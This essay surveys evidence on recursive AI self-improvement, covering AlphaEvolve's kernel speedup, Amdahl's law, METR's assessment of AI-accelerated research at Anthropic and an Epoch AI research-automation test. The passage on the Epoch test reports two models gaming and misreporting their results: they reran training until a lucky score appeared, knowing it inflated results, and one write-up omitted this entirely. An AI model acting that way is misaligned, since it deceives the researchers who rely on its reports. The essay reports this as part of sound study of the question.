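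The clearest figures come from MetaRSI, a system that modifies data and training pipelines. Its developers ran the original improver on one copy of a system and an updated improver on another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2, a 47 percent increase in productivity, so g is about 0.39. This is evidence that a system can improve its own improver, but with only two generations there is no second gain to compare, so k remains unknown. Two other studies did compare improvers from several successive rounds on the same starting system, and the later improvers did better. Neither study stated that the budgets were equal, so a later improver may have done better partly because it used more resources.

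*Hyperagents* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit its own procedure for making changes. It describes the system as "improving its own ability to improve". The system's changes included ways to measure performance and keep knowledge for later generations, which are the right kinds of change for a better rewriter. But Chen and colleagues note that when the researchers moved the evolved rewriter to new tasks, they moved the evolved task-solving agent with it. The rewriter therefore had a better starting point as well.

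In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from September 2026, Wen and colleagues find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but they don't think existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. That is a fair reading of the evidence, though acceleration remains unproven partly because suitable tests are lacking. Measuring even one feedback ratio would take three generations of rewriter with several full runs each, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't do enough runs to tell two generations apart.

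## Whether separate gains add up to faster AI progress

Most of the systems in those experiments rewrote an agent's code and left its language model unchanged. A company that trains its own models can also use them to improve the training of later models. For example, Gemini writes the edits that AlphaEvolve tests, and one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries made Gemini quicker to train. If each model helps people build the next one sooner, small gains could in principle lead to ever faster progress.

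### One kernel and 1 percent of training time

A kernel is a short program that carries out one kind of calculation on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication kernel by finding a better rule for dividing the matrices into blocks. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the change sped up the kernel by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

These figures imply that the kernel took up only a small share of the training time. Call that share p. If "sped up by 23 percent" means that the kernel now does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls from p to p/1.23, and the saving is

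p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187p.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives a share p of about 5 percent. If the 23 percent refers to time saved, then 0.23p = 0.01 and p is about 4 percent.

| Meaning of "23 percent" | Kernel's original share of training time | Most that further work on it could save |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| 23 percent less time | 4.3% | 3.4% |

The last column shows the kernel's share of the new, shorter training time. The 1 percent figure is rounded, so on the first reading the kernel's original share could be from about 3 to 8 percent.

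This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a part that takes a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With an infinitely fast kernel, training would still be less than 6 percent faster than it was originally, because everything else would take as long as before.

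If AlphaEvolve could speed up this kernel by a factor of 1.23 in every round, the first round would save 1 percent of the training time, the second 0.82 percent and the third 0.67 percent. The feedback ratio would be about 0.82 even though the kernel never became harder to improve.

### What the first gain contributes to the second

With a feedback ratio of one half, a first gain of 1 percent in training speed would grow to a total of about 2 percent. With a ratio of one, every round would bring another 1 percent, but training speed would still take about 70 rounds to double. Doubling would therefore take about 70 years if each round took a year, or almost six years if each took a month.

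The actual ratio for this gain is probably close to zero. Google could use the saved time to train the next Gemini about 1 percent longer, but that probably wouldn't noticeably improve the edits Gemini writes for AlphaEvolve. The next 1 percent would have to come mainly from people giving AlphaEvolve something else to optimize.

The 1 percent figure doesn't include savings in engineers' time. Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize such kernels from months of engineering work to days. Engineers can use that time for other work, which could help the next model more than the faster kernel does.

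### Gains that overlap

AlphaEvolve has improved other parts of Google's systems too. By May 2026, Google DeepMind had also credited it with a circuit that went into the company's next AI chip, a 20 percent cut in the extra data that its Spanner database writes to storage, and compiler ideas that made software nearly 9 percent smaller. These percentages can't be added together because each is a share of something different. A smaller program file, for instance, may not speed up training.

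Some of the gains combine. If training received a proportional share of the 0.7 percent of computing resources that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered, that rule and the faster matrix kernel together would let Google do about 1.7 percent more training. But gains can reduce each other's value. If a new chip made the matrix kernel twice as fast, the kernel's share of training time would fall from 5.3 to about 2.7 percent, and the same 23 percent speedup would save only half a percent of training time.

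Speeding up the rest of training can make a kernel speedup more valuable. If engineers made everything except the kernel twice as fast, the kernel's share of training time would rise to about 10 percent, and the same kernel speedup would save almost 2 percent. Improvements spread across training can therefore keep each other valuable, unlike repeated improvements to one part. This is the best reason to think that a system working on many parts of AI development could do better than AlphaEvolve did with one kernel.

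### When experiments and judgment become the bottleneck

Amdahl's law applies to research projects too. A hypothetical ten-week project might involve five weeks of coding, four of waiting for experiments to run and one of deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 weeks, and the team gets 82 percent more done per year. Making the coding another ten times as fast shortens the project only to 5.05 weeks, a further gain of 9 percent, because waiting and deciding still take five weeks.

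The team can change how it works, for example by running experiments that need less computing or testing ideas it would once have skipped because they took too long to code. Amdahl's law gives the limit on speedup for a fixed mix of work, but people usually change the mix when one part gets faster. More computers also shorten the wait, but they count as outside effort.

### When ideas get harder to find

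Research can also slow down because people find the easy improvements first. The best-known evidence is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measured research productivity in various fields by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now took more than 18 times as many researchers. The paper also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

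Chips are an especially useful comparison because engineers use computers to design them, so better chips helped produce better chips for decades. Even with this feedback, the industry needed far more people to maintain the same rate of progress.

AI research could differ because, if AI systems can do the research, better software provides more researchers as well as better products. Economists model this with a number, usually called r, which is how many times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the amount it does per year grows in proportion to the software's efficiency, and nothing else limits progress. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is above 1, so the threshold is 1, as it is for the feedback ratio.

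In a 2025 forecast, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. The table shows what such values would mean if the first doubling took a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 98 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
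| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.3 years |

An estimate that includes both 2.3 years and 98 years hardly constrains the answer. The uncertainty is so large partly because researchers have few good measures of past effort in AI software, and because software improved while computing power was growing quickly, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Computing power also changes the threshold. Tadepalli cites a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

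(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, as opposed to the final training of a model. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that researchers need this compute to find out which ideas work, and that it is useless without ideas to test. If AI multiplied only labor while research compute stayed fixed, r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. The threshold would be lower if better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

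### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The strongest evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the evidence as benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself.

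Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

The published part of the case depends mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

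The unreleased models make a lasting speedup seem more likely than a single jump. But Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speedup.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help its competitors go faster, is plausible, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. It seems likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but the factor of two is much less certain.

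### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One person told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more ideas.

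If the 80 percent is right, AI must have sped up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A model's abilities grow through more training compute and through better software. If training compute supplied between a third and a half of the old growth and hasn't sped up, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
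2. Better software requires both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to increase by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor every month.
4. After several months of this, the required increase in labor may have reached about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People can also get much faster at their own tasks without the company's research speeding up as much.

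A third estimate is based on code output at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. This result is compatible with the estimate of about ten times, but its lower bound is far below that.

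Research compute could explain much of the gap. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress would require labor to rise 5.3-fold if research compute stayed fixed, but only 2.5-fold if compute also rose 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra research compute brings AI's share of the speedup below half.

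This is a serious objection to the figure of 80 percent, because only training compute has been ruled out, not research compute. The objection's strength depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiments, which Tadepalli's argument from incentives can't establish. It is also unclear how to assign credit, since the extra computers may have been worth buying only because AI gave researchers more ideas to test. For the feedback ratio, though, they count as outside effort regardless of why Anthropic bought them.

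Another possible cause is a change in how companies train their models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. People developed that approach, so one big human idea could explain the speedup. It probably doesn't fully explain the speedup at Anthropic, because the company released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before METR's dividing line.

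### What the companies say

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, it amended the documents to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

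The statement is therefore partly a forecast. A company has reasons to exaggerate such a forecast to investors and to play it down to regulators. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

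Google DeepMind has described a similar trend without giving numbers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports two November 2026 interviews with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory. He credited Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases to AI systems that help develop their successors. AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next versions of Gemini and run experiments with it. He said the laboratory was still far from running the whole cycle without people.

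Google hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from their work. More frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models. The remarks mainly confirm that Google, like Anthropic, gives AI a role in this work.

### A test with a known answer

A more direct test is to give AI systems a research problem and see whether they can solve it without help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. It compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.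 Each got 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the rules, 15 percent remained, and that seems to have come from copying existing methods.

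Both models also reported inflated results. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one did well by luck. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Program searches have often selected lucky candidates too, but here the models also wrote the account people would use to judge the result. People therefore have to check every finding, which uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

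Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the human method in training, but neither matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that coming up with the method was only part of the difficulty, and that carrying out a long series of experiments was also hard.

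The test covers one method, so a different problem might have suited the models better. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, the test is good evidence that in late 2026 AI could not yet replace a research team on this kind of problem.

This is consistent with METR's conclusion. According to Brinsa, METR mainly describes AI helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. People at Anthropic can choose the questions and reject bad results while AI writes most of the code. Such a team may work much faster than before and still stop if the people leave. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes two views of this kind of work. Some observers see the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the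 1960s, while others see something more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

### How research agents differ from a program search

In a program search like AlphaEvolve's, a person chooses the program to improve, so a run on one kernel can't show that a different part of training would be a better target. A research agent can choose experiments, write the code, interpret the results and decide what to do next. It can switch between training data and kernels, so its gains aren't limited by the 5 percent ceiling of a single kernel.

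Its discoveries can also go into the next model's weights. A better training method, unlike a better scaffold, could improve the model that proposes the next idea. In a program search, this would be like replacing the variation operator with a better one after every round.

Research agents are at a disadvantage because they seldom have an exact score that is quick to compute. AlphaEvolve can time a kernel in moments, but testing a new training method may take days, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Judging whether a result is new or worth pursuing can require an expert. More of the work therefore consists of experiments and judgment, which became the bottleneck in the ten-week project.

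Some systems fall between the two. Anthropic ran nine agents in parallel on the question of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Each agent started with a different research direction, but people had fixed the question and a single score for all of them. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could reach with perfect supervision. If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model could get 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent closes half of the gap. With a score like this, agents can improve their methods for hours without a person judging each attempt, much as AlphaEvolve does. On questions that lack such a score, they would face the difficulties that Epoch AI found.

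### The gain after this one

Calculating a feedback ratio requires two proportional gains, but METR's assessment gives only one. Suppose AI's share is 80 percent of a doubling, so that AI alone made research 1.8 times as productive in a year. With a feedback ratio of one, AI would multiply productivity by 1.8 again the next year, bringing its contribution to about 3.2 times the old pace. With a ratio of one half, its contribution would reach about 2.4 times the old pace. METR's uncertainty range, from 1.3 to 3 times, is about twice as wide as the difference between those outcomes.

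Cotra expects that the gains could compound extremely fast, and says that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. This assumes that none of the limits above reduces the ratio much. METR supports Cotra in that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right about the size of the speedup, informed forecasts were too low.

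A growing research budget could hide a low feedback ratio at Anthropic. To rule this out, METR or another outside group would need yearly figures for Anthropic's research compute and staffing, and an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed with last year's models and this year's resources. Anthropic could test part of this directly by giving some teams an older model for several months, with the same computing budget as other teams.
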